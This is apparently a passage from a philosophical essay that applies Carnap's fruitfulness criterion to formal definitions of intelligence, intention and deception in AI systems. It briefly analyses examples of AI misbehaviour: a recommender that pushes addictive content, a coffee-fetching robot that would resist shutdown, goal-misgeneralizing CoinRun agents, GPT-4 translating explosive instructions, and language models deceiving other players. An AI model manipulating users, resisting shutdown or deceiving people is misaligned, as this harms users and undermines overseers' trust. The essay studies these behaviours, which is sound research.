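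Definitions help partly by keeping statements short. Suppose the first of twenty definitions uses a term from the original vocabulary twice, and each later definition uses the previous definition's term twice. Written out in full, the last definition would contain the original term more than a million times, and no one would spot a pattern in it.

Defining a term also draws attention to the things it covers. Anyone could have written the phrase "cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and has gills throughout life", or countless descriptions of less interesting groups. By naming this group, zoologists singled it out as one whose members might have other things in common.

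The objection also overlooks the everyday word. Eliminability lets people replace the explicatum with terms from causal models, but it doesn't let them replace it with the vague word they had before. Conservativeness concerns only what people can deduce, and nobody can deduce from a definition that one kind of chatbot deceives more often than another. To find that out, someone has to decide what to count and then measure it.

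This is a good reply, but it makes fruitfulness depend on what researchers do with a definition, so nobody can establish it by studying the definition alone. It is also too generous, because almost any abbreviation might help somebody notice something. Anyone who defends a definition this way should be able to name the regularity and give a reason to think people would have missed it, or could not have tested it, without the definition.

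### Theorems the author wanted in advance

A paper can contain many theorems about a definition and still reveal little. The proofs may all be *desideratum proofs*, which show that the definition has properties its author wanted in advance. Such a proof is evidence of similarity, as is a good score on test cases.

Suppose the cheese is on the left nine times out of ten, and someone says that a mouse pursues the cheese if it gets the cheese more often than any mouse could without paying attention to where the cheese is. A mouse that pays no attention does best by always going left, which succeeds 90% of the time. We can prove that this mouse does not pursue the cheese, but the author wrote the definition to get that result.

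Now let *q* be the probability that the cheese is on the left, with *q* at least one half but less than 1, and let *u* be the mouse's success rate. A little algebra gives

*a* − *b* ≥ (*u* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

If a mouse gets the cheese 95% of the time when *q* is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.05/0.1, or one half. So the mouse must be at least 50 percentage points more likely to go left when the cheese is on the left than when it is on the right. Although nobody wrote the definition to get this number, an observer can work it out from the success rate alone, without seeing which way the mouse went.

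The result also leads to a prediction. Suppose an experimenter quietly reverses the odds, so that the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, and the mouse keeps its policy. The same algebra shows that it will still succeed at least 55% of the time. Although the two mice's success rates differed by only five points before the change, the mouse that always goes left will drop from 90% to 10%.

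One can tell the two kinds of theorem apart by asking what the author would have done if the proof had failed. The theorem is a desideratum proof if the author would have changed the definition, and a discovery if the author would have accepted the failure as a finding about the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar division when it assesses Carnap's account of confirmation. It counts the recovery of traditional patterns of inductive reasoning as similarity, and the new connection with fields that use probability, such as statistics and economics, as fruitfulness.

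Conflicts between desiderata can lead to discoveries. Each of the two truisms about "confirms" seemed a reasonable requirement for a definition, and people learned something about the concept from the proof that the two together lead to absurd results.

### Five checks, with temperature as the example

The following five checks are one reading of what Carnap and the commentators discussed here wrote about fruitfulness. None of these writers provided a list of tests for it.

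1. **A new theorem.** Someone has proved a result with the definition that is not a desideratum proof.
2. **A prediction.** The concept leads to a definite prediction about cases that nobody used to choose or adjust the definition.
3. **A measuring procedure.** People can find out whether, or to what degree, the concept applies to a real system, and those who measure separately get similar answers.
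4. **A link to an established theory.** Researchers can use the definition to bring in results from a theory that already works.
5. **An advantage over a simpler substitute.** People can do something with the concept that they could not do as well with a cruder one.

Temperature, Carnap's model of a fruitful concept, passes all of them.

It passes the first because of the theory of heat engines. If an engine takes in heat at temperature *T*₁ and gives off waste heat at a lower temperature *T*₂, both measured from absolute zero, the second law of thermodynamics implies that it can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*₂/*T*₁ of the heat into work. For steam at 500 kelvins and a river at 300 kelvins, the limit is 40%. The people who made the first thermometers did not have this result in mind. Lord Kelvin later used the theory of these engines to define a better temperature scale, on which the formula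 holds partly by definition. So a theorem discovered about one explicatum can become a desideratum for the next.

For the second check, suppose someone marks a thermometer using only freezing and boiling water. If they mix one kilogram of water at 80 °C with three kilograms at 20 °C, and little heat escapes, the mixture should reach (80 + 3 × 20)/4 = 35 °C. They did not use the mixture to mark the scale, so the prediction could fail.

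Thermometers provide the measuring procedure. People who disagree about whether a bath is warm can agree on the reading, and mercury, gas and electrical thermometers give nearly the same answer, although they work in different ways. Temperature is also linked to an established theory, mechanics. The average kinetic energy of a gas's molecules is proportional to the gas's temperature above absolute zero, so physicists can calculate how a gas behaves from the way its molecules move. Redescribing temperature in mechanical terms would not have been enough if no results from mechanics had come with it.

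The obvious simpler substitute, "warmer than", lets us predict that the mixture will be warmer than the cold water and cooler than the hot water, but not that it will reach 35 °C.

Adding the checks into a score would be a mistake because they play different roles. New theorems and successful predictions are closest to what Carnap asked for. Measurement and links to other theories matter mainly because they help people find such theorems and predictions. The psychologists in Carnap's example had an exact procedure for measuring their concept but still dropped it. The fifth check is a control that keeps us from crediting a complicated definition with results that a simple one could have produced. For example, a definition of deception should let testers predict something they could not predict by counting false statements.

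Some philosophers would reject any fixed list of requirements for fruitfulness. Philip Kitcher argued that much of science, including biology, is not mainly a search for laws, and that a concept is fruitful if it helps answer significant questions. Mark Pinder judges a new concept by whether it helps its proposer make progress towards their own theoretical goals, but denies that this makes every new concept acceptable. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) applies Carnap's requirements to the explanations that AI systems provide, and allows each definition of explainability to have its own standard of fruitfulness.

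Österblom objects that case-specific criteria give too little guidance to someone constructing a concept. They also make rival definitions hard to compare, because each may succeed by its own author's standard. With the five checks, researchers can still choose which questions to pursue, but they must all show the same kinds of result.

### Precedents from the study of intelligence

The closest precedents concern definitions of intelligence. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, used Carnap's requirements to judge five approaches to AI. These approaches aim to reproduce the structure of the brain, human behaviour, the ability to solve hard problems, particular mental functions such as learning and planning, or a general principle of rational action. Wang describes both a person and a computer by their sequences of inputs, internal states and actions, and states each approach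 as a claim about which of these must be similar. For instance, a simulated brain must be similar to a human in all three, while a machine that imitates human behaviour must be similar only in inputs and actions.

Wang understands fruitfulness as guidance for research. A good definition should set a clear goal, help with existing problems and give the field its own subject matter. This is a looser standard than Carnap's, since a definition could guide research for decades without leading to any laws.

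Wang draws some interesting consequences from definitions of AI and intelligence. If AI means getting computers to solve problems that only humans can solve, a problem stops qualifying as soon as a computer solves it, so the field can never succeed. Wang argues that whether "superintelligence" makes sense also depends on the definition. If intelligence is a set of problems a system can solve, machines can overtake people by solving more of them. If it consists of certain general principles of thought, a machine that follows those principles may be more powerful than people, but people can still understand it, and there is no higher level for it to reach. Because definitions are conservative, choosing the second one settles only whether to call a future machine "superintelligent", not what it will be able to do or whether people will be able to control it.

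Wang says that choosing between definitions is a compromise, like a weighted sum of scores, and that researchers decide the weights "subjectively". Wang's preferred definition is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, points out that Wang argues for this definition together with an associated research project, a reasoning system called NARS. Another reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving slightly more importance to success at tasks, partly to fit how people talk about animals and human experts. Researchers with different projects can reasonably disagree about which definition guides research best.

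Chen, who builds on Wang's method, replaces general guidance with two more specific tests. *Testability* asks whether researchers have a reasonable way to test for intelligence at an acceptable cost. *Reflection* asks whether a subject that does better in the test is also likely to do better in similar real-world conditions, other things being equal. These correspond roughly to a measuring procedure and a prediction about new cases. Chen reached the following verdicts on the six existing definitions:

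| Intelligence as | Fruitfulness, according to Chen | A main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| IQ test scores | High for people, doubtful for AI | Excludes anyone who cannot take the test |
| Solving complex problems | Doubtful, especially for very capable systems | No exact meaning for "complex" |
| Maximising reward | Works between AI systems, but not between AI and people | Can favour short-sighted greed |
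| Adapting to environments | Limited, since nobody can test every environment | Would include viruses |
| Learning efficiently | Satisfactory on both tests | Would make children more intelligent than adults |
| Predicting | High on both tests | Would include weather forecasting systems |

Prediction does best of the six, and Chen extends it by defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. On this view, a person who foresees rain and takes an umbrella shows more intelligence than one who foresees it and gets wet.

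The verdicts come without numbers or stated weights, and some could have gone the other way. To show that success at complex problems may not carry over to the real world, Chen imagines an AI system that predicts which customers a bank should lend to. It does well on the young Japanese men in its training data and little better than chance on a 50-year-old American. But the system makes predictions, so the example should count equally against defining intelligence as prediction. Chen could answer that reflection requires only *similar* conditions, but that would protect the problem-solving definition too.

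The case for Chen's own definition has the same weakness. Chen proposes testing it in *microworlds*, simulated environments in which researchers control what each subject knows and sees, but does not report running any such tests. In one example, a tester gives a laundry robot a weather forecast, asks it when to hang out the clothes, and later checks how wet they are. Psychologists already use microworlds to study complex problem-solving, so microworlds give Chen's definition no advantage over that rival. Under exactness, Chen argues that the new definition comes closer to how people predict, but this is a point about similarity. Chen also admits that the definition is less simple than prediction alone. To pass the fifth check, the definition would have to help testers predict something about subjects' performance that they could not predict from the accuracy of the subjects' predictions.

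The IQ example is more encouraging, though Chen rejects the definition. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a meta-analysis that Chen cites found a correlation of 0.43 between intelligence tests and tests of complex problem-solving. But these generalisations are about people. Developers have built AI systems specifically to solve IQ test problems, and a high score from such a system may indicate little about what else it can do. Similarly, if a definition of deception supports good predictions about people, researchers still need to check whether it does so for language models.

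### Judging a definition before the results are in

Many concepts have proved fruitful only long after someone defined them. The ellipse was fruitful as a logical concept from the start, and Apollonius of Perga proved theorems about it around 200 BC. But it did not appear in Johannes Kepler's empirical law of planetary motion until 1609. Justus notes that scientists may fail to see the laws that a more precise concept would let them state. Chen says that only the future can show whether a definition is truly fruitful.

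The examples are also chosen in hindsight. Temperature looks like an obvious success because physics textbooks are full of laws that contain it. Exact concepts that weren't fruitful rarely appear in textbooks, so we can easily overestimate how often exact concepts are fruitful.

Carnap asked only that a fruitful concept be useful for *formulating* laws. Experimenters can find out later whether the laws are true. A reader can check a definition as soon as it appears, by asking whether it lets anyone state a general hypothesis specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. Carnap's wording is more helpful than the interpretation Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck suggest, in which fruitfulness means producing new knowledge. Nobody could judge a concept by that standard until the knowledge arrived, and Österblom thinks this makes the criterion useless to someone who is still constructing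 one.

The checks also take different amounts of time. The paper that introduces a definition can already include a new theorem or measuring procedure. Testing a prediction might take months if the definition applies to language models, and finding a useful link to another theory may take decades. A judgment that a definition is unfruitful therefore needs a date, and it is better supported if people have looked for results, as Carnap's psychologists had, than if nobody has tried.

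## Intention defined by what an agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed

A person can intend to visit Rome next year, raise an arm intentionally, or open a window with the intention of cooling the room. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines only the intention *with which* an agent acts, as in the window example. Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so by this definition she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

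Lawyers have a similar notion of intention. Under a definition by Duff, someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want the result, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies this definition to AI systems trained by reward. The difficult part of the definition is the word "because", which Ward and colleagues replace with a comparison that anyone with a causal model of the agent's situation can calculate.

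### Three versions of the definition

In the simplest version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So Bob intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

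This version fails when an agent has several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax bill, and none of these benefits alone would persuade her. Suppose each is worth 2 units to her and the gift costs 3. Giving is worth 6 − 3 = 3. If one benefit were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth only 2, so she would still give. If two were guaranteed, keeping it would be worth 4, and she would stop. Ward and colleagues therefore allow the guarantee to cover a set of outcomes, provided that no smaller set would change the agent's choice. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends each one. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, but she does not intend this, because guaranteeing the newsletter is never needed to change her choice.

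The final version accounts for chance. Suppose a spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield, but some signals get lost, and a submarine that receives no signal may still enter the minefield by chance. The spy intends only the sinkings that the signals cause. So the guarantee must also cover as few *settings* as possible, where a setting specifies everything in the model that chance decides.

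### The formal condition

Let π be the policy the agent follows, and let π̂ be an alternative from a *reference set* of policies it could have followed instead. We want to know whether the agent intentionally causes the value of a variable O in a setting *e*. To show that it does, we need a set of variables Y that includes O, and for each of them a set of settings *w*, with *e* among the settings chosen for O, such that

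E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π̂, with Y given the values it has under π in the settings *w*)

and no smaller choice of Y or *w* satisfies the inequality.

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if some results of its actual policy were guaranteed. If the right side is at least as large, the actual policy has no advantage over the alternative beyond those results. Requiring the smallest set of results that meets this condition excludes side effects such as the newsletter.

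The probabilities and utilities represent the agent's own beliefs and preferences. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a case philosophers have long discussed. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model of the world, the pedestrian and his uncle are two different people, so he does not intentionally kill either of them.

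### A recommender system, worked by hand

In Ward and colleagues' main example, a user prefers either comedy or drama, each with probability 0.5. A recommender observes this preference and then shows comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches if the content is addictive or matches the preference. The recommender gets a utility of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | User prefers comedy | User prefers drama | Expected utility |
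|---|---|---|---|
| Always addictive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Helpful (match the preference) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Suppose the recommender always shows addictive content, and the reference set contains only "always comedy". With nothing guaranteed, the inequality is 1 ≤ ½, which is false. If we guarantee that users who prefer drama will watch, "always comedy" rises to ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and the inequality holds. Guaranteeing that comedy fans will watch changes nothing, because they would watch comedy anyway. Guaranteeing that both groups will watch would also work, but it covers more than necessary. So the recommender intends the user to watch when the user prefers drama, but not when the user prefers comedy.

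If the helpful policy is instead the only alternative, the inequality holds without guaranteeing any outcome, because that policy already has an expected utility of 1. The smallest set of outcomes to guarantee is therefore empty, so by this definition the recommender intends nothing, even though it shows the same content to the same users.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the recommender intends the user to watch, but they do not name a reference set. Their conclusion holds for both kinds of user if the alternative is to show everyone the opposite of what they like, because that policy has an expected utility of 0 and the guarantee therefore has to cover both settings. If the reference set contains both "always comedy" and the helpful policy, the answer depends on how we read the requirement that *an* alternative satisfy the inequality. "Always comedy" still gives an intention if we look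 for smaller choices using only that alternative, but if we use every alternative, the tie with the helpful policy removes the intention.

The reference set comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), whose definition of intention Ward and colleagues set out to improve. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents instead. On this approach, what an agent intends depends on the alternatives to its action, so a claim about intention is incomplete unless it specifies them.

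A safety researcher would most like to know why the recommender shows addictive content rather than helpful content. Under the formal definition, it has no reason, because it is indifferent between the two. The helpful and addictive policies also give the same intention when each is compared with "always comedy", so finding that a recommender intends its users to watch does not distinguish a manipulative system from a helpful one.

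We could add a variable for whether the user gets hooked, which happens only with addictive content and makes the user watch. The recommender then intends to hook drama fans if we compare its policy with "always comedy", but does not intend to hook anyone if we compare it with the helpful policy. Two analysts who agree about every number in the model could therefore disagree about whether the recommender intends to hook people, because they chose different policies for comparison.

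Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate the complaint that the reference set leaves too much room for ad hoc choices. They suggest comparing an action with doing nothing, with what people expect, or with what society regards as the moral choice. In another example, an agent saves one person instead of two because saving two would ruin a pair of shoes. Comparing this with doing nothing misses the intention to spare the shoes, so they add the moral choice to the reference set to get the answer they want.

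### What the new definition repairs

For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent *intends to affect* a variable if it passes a test much like the one above, but without the settings. The agent intends to bring about a particular *value* of the variable if it also thinks that value is possible and no other possible value would be better for the agent.

This second step causes trouble when the best outcome is a matter of luck. Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, and the recommender cannot influence whether this happens. The recommender scores 0 if the user switches off, 1 if the user watches awake, and 2 if the user falls asleep and the app runs all night. Under the older definition, it intends the user to fall asleep, because this is the best possible outcome, and does not intend the user to watch awake, although this is why it chose its policy. Under the new definition,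 it intends the user to watch awake but not to fall asleep, because what it shows does not affect whether the user falls asleep.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner saw part of the difficulty. They note that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot but does not quite intend to, and suggest counting all reasonably good outcomes instead of only the best. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) also calls the best-outcome requirement extreme.

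The repair leaves another problem unsolved. A student who studies gets good grades, which lead to a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each and studying costs 1, so studying is worth 19. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10, so the student would still study. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and not studying would be worth 20, so the student would not study. Guaranteeing the grades is enough to change the choice, so under the definition the student intends the grades but not the job. Ward and colleagues keep the rule that causes this, so their definition gives the same result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, and assign it the 10 units previously assigned to the grades. The student then also intends the job, although their behavior is unchanged.

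### Agreement with ordinary and legal use

The examples of Bob, Alice, the spy and Louis test the definition for similarity. Ward and colleagues also compare it with requirements from Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), which draws on criminal and civil law. They list seven requirements and claim that their definition meets six. For example, an agent must foresee an intended result but need not think it likely, and an agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means. A robot that fetches coffee therefore intends to get the beans and to resist being switched off on the way.

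One of the six is doubtful. Ashton requires that intention not depend on success, since the law also punishes failed attempts. Suppose a robotic surgeon has a patient who will certainly die without an operation and will probably die with one. If the patient dies, the surgeon still intended to save them. But the formal condition concerns outcomes that occur in a given setting, and in this one the patient does not survive. Ward and colleagues reply that intention depends on the agent's model, not on reality. Their reply covers an agent that wrongly expected to succeed, but not a surgeon who knew the operation might fail. The obvious remedy is to say that an agent intends whatever it intentionally causes in at least one setting it considers possible.

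Ward and colleagues do not claim to meet the requirement concerning *oblique* intent, which covers side effects that the agent knows are practically certain. Suppose a man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, and says he did not want to kill the passengers. By Ward and colleagues' test, he did not intend their deaths, but an English jury can convict him of murder if he knew the deaths were virtually certain.

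Ashton handles such cases with a separate condition that ignores the agent's utility. A side effect is obliquely intended if its probability exceeds some threshold, either given the action or given that the action achieves its purpose. The second option matters if the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the deaths are then unlikely given the action but certain if the bomber gets his money. Ward and colleagues say they are defining direct intent, so leaving out oblique intent is a legitimate choice of explicandum, but a court that used their definition alone would acquit people it should convict.

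### What the theorems establish

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model. If the alternative policy produced the same outcome in some setting, guaranteeing the outcome there would change nothing, so the smallest choice of settings would leave that one out. The proof shows that the definition meets a desideratum on Ashton's list, which the older definition failed. A definition without this property would have needed repair.

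Ward and colleagues' proof also shows that an intended outcome must be one that would not have happened under the alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain actual causes with an example in which Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy waits to throw his own rock if she does not. Her throw is an actual cause of the breakage, even though the bottle would have broken anyway. But if Suzy knows about Billy, and her only options are to throw or not to throw, then by this result she does not intentionally break the bottle. Most people would say she does. Similarly, an AI agent would not count as intentionally deleting a file if it were certain that a second agent would otherwise have deleted it.

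A further theorem shows that if an agent intentionally causes the value of O, the causal influence diagram must contain a path of arrows from the agent's decision through O to its utility. Another shows that for any diagram with such a path, some choice of parameters makes the agent intend a value of O. An analyst can therefore rule out some intentions without knowing any probabilities. For example, if no path leads from a user's opinions to a recommender's utility, the recommender cannot intend to change those opinions.

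*Agent Incentives* had already proved that the same path is the criterion for an *instrumental control incentive*. Roughly, an agent has this incentive over O if its expected utility would change if O responded to a different decision while everything else responded to the actual one. Ward and colleagues conclude that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else.

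A shared path is weak evidence for this, because it shows only which diagrams allow each concept to apply. In the recommender example, both optimal policies have an expected utility of 1. If the user's watching responded as though the recommender had shown comedy, expected utility would fall to ½, so there is an incentive to control whether the user watches, whatever the reference set. Yet when the helpful policy is the only alternative in the reference set, the recommender intends nothing, so the paper's own example has the incentive without the intention. Researchers can use the theorem to prevent some intentions by removing a path from the design, but they could already use the 2021 result to remove the corresponding incentive in the same way.

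The remaining theorem connects the definition with experiments. Nobody can read a system's beliefs and utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues also define *behavioural* intention, in which a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed, again with the smallest possible choice of outcomes and settings. They prove that this agrees with the original definition if the agent chooses an optimal policy after every possible intervention and leaves its baseline policy only for strictly higher utility. The proof uses the second condition to ensure that the agent returns to the baseline whenever the guarantee produces a tie in utility.

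This theorem comes closest to new knowledge, because it gives conditions under which a tester could infer a system's reasons from its behaviour. But it assumes nearly everything that is in doubt about real AI systems. If an agent always does what is best for it, a change in its behaviour reveals what it wanted. The theorem does not establish how far to trust the test when a system sometimes errs or reacts to the wording of a question.

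### CoinRun agents

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an AI agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Agents did this much less often if the coin was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

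According to Ward and colleagues, the ordinary agent did not intend to get the coin, because it kept running right even when the coin was directly in front of it. The agent trained on varied levels did intend to get it, because it stopped heading for the end.

These conclusions are plausible, but the experiments did not carry out the test in the definition. They made the coin easy to get by putting it in front of the agent, but a guaranteed coin would be awarded whatever the agent did. In Langosco and colleagues' version, reaching the coin also ends the level, so an agent that takes a nearby coin has no chance to keep running.

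The definition also depends on what counts as a change of policy. A trained CoinRun agent is a fixed rule that turns images into moves. Moving the coin changes the images but not the rule, so strictly speaking neither agent changed its policy. The definition concerns the policy the agent would adopt if it could adapt to the guarantee, which is a pre-policy intervention in Kenton and colleagues' terms. Here that would mean retraining the agents in a game that always awards the coin. All behaviour would then earn the same reward, and the ordinary agent would probably not learn to run right. Its policy would have changed, so by the behavioural definition it intended to get the coin after all. This reverses the verdict and shows that the retraining test measures what the training rewarded, not what the trained agent pursues.

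Simpler methods had already revealed the agents' behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compared the agents with an imaginary one that cannot see the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, and suggests the small difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

### GPT-4

The other demonstrations used GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Ward and colleagues wrote a prompt, added words to guarantee some outcome, and checked whether the meaning of the reply changed. They show one reply for each prompt and don't report how often each kind of reply occurred.

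In one case, a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat, but it recommended the aspirin when the user added that an ambulance was on the way. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help. In another case, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. It hinted at a yellow fruit, and stopped hinting if the user had already said the word. As a control, they had the user say "apple" instead, and GPT-4 went on hinting, which shows that not just any mention of fruit changes the reply.

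In one case, which had no control, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused to translate them. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues concede that this may be a mistake. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the extra words made it give harmlessness more weight against helpfulness. In that case, informing the user may have been intentional. A tester could begin by naming C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the guarantee would not explain the change in its reply.

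Chatbots are generally difficult to test because a sentence added to a prompt to guarantee an outcome can also give the model new information, change the role it plays or affect its priorities. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can guess an animal's basic drives fairly safely, but have much less idea which drives, if any, to attribute to a language model. If a chatbot only converses, testers also have no other behaviour to compare with its words.

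### Related tests and later work

*Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) proposes a test in which the experimenter blocks an effect, instead of guaranteeing it, and checks whether the agent still acts. If athletes stop practising when officials bar them from competitions, they were practising to win medals. The two tests often agree, but they lack the unconditional agreement that supported the definition of computability. In the example of Alice's donation, blocking one of her three benefits leaves her with 4 − 3 = 1, so she still gives, and the experimenter finds no intended effect unless they block two at once.

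Some later proposals score intention instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis, uses an "intention quotient" between 0 and 1 to measure how close an agent's policy comes to achieving or avoiding a goal. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose averaging scores for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, but they have not yet tried this on real systems.

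The underlying idea has fared better than the formula. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model sometimes sends its message too late to influence the other player, so misleading them brings no immediate benefit. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asks whether a model favours a falsehood only when it brings an advantage. Both vary what the behaviour can achieve and check whether the behaviour changes. Shkolnikov also warns against treating an objective supplied by the prompt as the model's own. That warning applies to the banana case, where GPT-4's objective came from the prompt.

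### How the definition does on the five checks

The definition does poorly at producing new theorems. The theorems about causes and paths show only that it meets its desiderata. The equivalence theorem is more informative, but only about ideal agents. The result in Suzy's case is surprising, but it counts against the definition's similarity to the ordinary concept of intention.

Nobody has yet used the definition to make a successful prediction about an AI system. One reason is that the definition makes changing course when an outcome is guaranteed part of what it means to intend that outcome, so seeing a system change course doesn't confirm a prediction. A tester would have to infer the intention from one intervention and use it to predict the response to a different one. For example, after seeing GPT-4 stop hinting once the user says "banana", a tester might predict that it would also give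 up a different strategy, such as telling a story about a fruit seller, once the user says the word.

The definition provides a measuring procedure, but not yet a reliable one. The result can depend on the reference set, the choice of variables and the wording of the guarantee, and no one has checked whether separate testers get the same answer. Ward and colleagues say that checking every smallest set is infeasible in practice. A model with 20 variables has more than a million sets to consider.

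The definition's best result is its link to an established theory. Because the definition uses causal influence diagrams, researchers can rule out some intentions by inspecting a diagram, and can state precisely how intention differs from an incentive. However, most of the useful results about incentives came before the definition.

The definition also hasn't shown an advantage over a simpler substitute. The CoinRun and GPT-4 demonstrations used only its simplest version, and a tester could have run them all by asking, "Would it still do this if it already had what it wanted?" The full condition is more useful in worked examples such as the recommender, where it shows that the question has no answer until someone names the alternative. This clarifies the word "intends", but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's reference set had already made that clarification possible. As of December 2026, the definition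 is a careful explication of direct intent that has yet to prove fruitful. It may still prove fruitful as a component of other definitions, including one of deception.

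## Deception defined in causal games

An agent can act with an intention and deceive nobody, so a definition of deception also has to cover what the other party ends up believing. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from the philosopher Thomas Carson's account: to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one does not hold oneself. They restate it for a causal game with a signaller, S, and a target, T. S deceives T about a proposition if:

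1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. S does not believe the proposition.

The notion of intention here is an earlier version of the one in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. S intends to influence T's decision if S would have acted differently had T been certain to make that decision anyway.

### Belief as acceptance

Philosophers distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, or acting as though one were certain of it. Ward and colleagues treat belief as acceptance. In their definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knows the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. To apply the test, an analyst adds an information link to the diagram so that the agent observes whether the proposition is true, then compares the agent's decisions with and without the link.

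A driver who crosses a bridge at normal speed acts as though it will hold, and would turn back if they knew it would not, so they believe it will hold. The driver also acts as they would if they knew that the Moon had a liquid core, but they would still cross if they knew it did not. They therefore fail the second half of the test, which requires that they would act differently, and we can't credit them with a belief about the Moon.

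This definition lets us say what an AI system believes without first settling what goes on inside it. But the test cannot distinguish a driver who is sure the bridge will hold from one who thinks it has a 90% chance of holding and takes the risk.

### Accidents and mistakes

Two examples show why the definition has conditions about S as well as T. In one, a submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield to another submarine, but noise garbles the message and the second crew forms a false belief. The signaller meant to influence the other submarine's course, but not to send it into the mines, so this is not deception. The definition excludes this case only if "T's decision" in condition 1 means the particular decision T made. If intending to influence T in some way were enough, the honest submarine would meet all three conditions, since it does not itself believe the false location.

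In the other example, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire intends the player to accept the call, and the player now has a false belief. Condition 3 excludes this case because the umpire believed the call.

### The war game

The main example is a small game adapted from the economics of signalling. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. S knows its type, but T does not. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. S gets 2 points if T does not attack. S also gets 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak, whether or not T attacks.

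| S's points | T does not attack | T attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong S defends | 3 | 1 |
| Strong S retreats | 2 | 0 |
| Weak S defends | 2 | 0 |
| Weak S retreats | 3 | 1 |

T gets 1 point for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong S alone, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A strong S gets 3 points, the most it can get. A weak S gets 2 points by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because T would attack. When T sees S defend, T still has a 90% chance of being right by not attacking. Neither player can do better by changing only its own policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

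When a weak S defends, T does not attack, just as if it knew that S was strong. T would have attacked had it known that S was weak. So T believes the proposition "S is strong", which is false.

The test for intention compares S's policy with the honest one, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. Always defending gives S an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points, while honesty gives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If T were certain not to attack, honesty would give 3 and S would prefer it, so S defends in order to stop T attacking. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it does not believe that it is strong. All three conditions hold, and S deceives T whenever S is weak.

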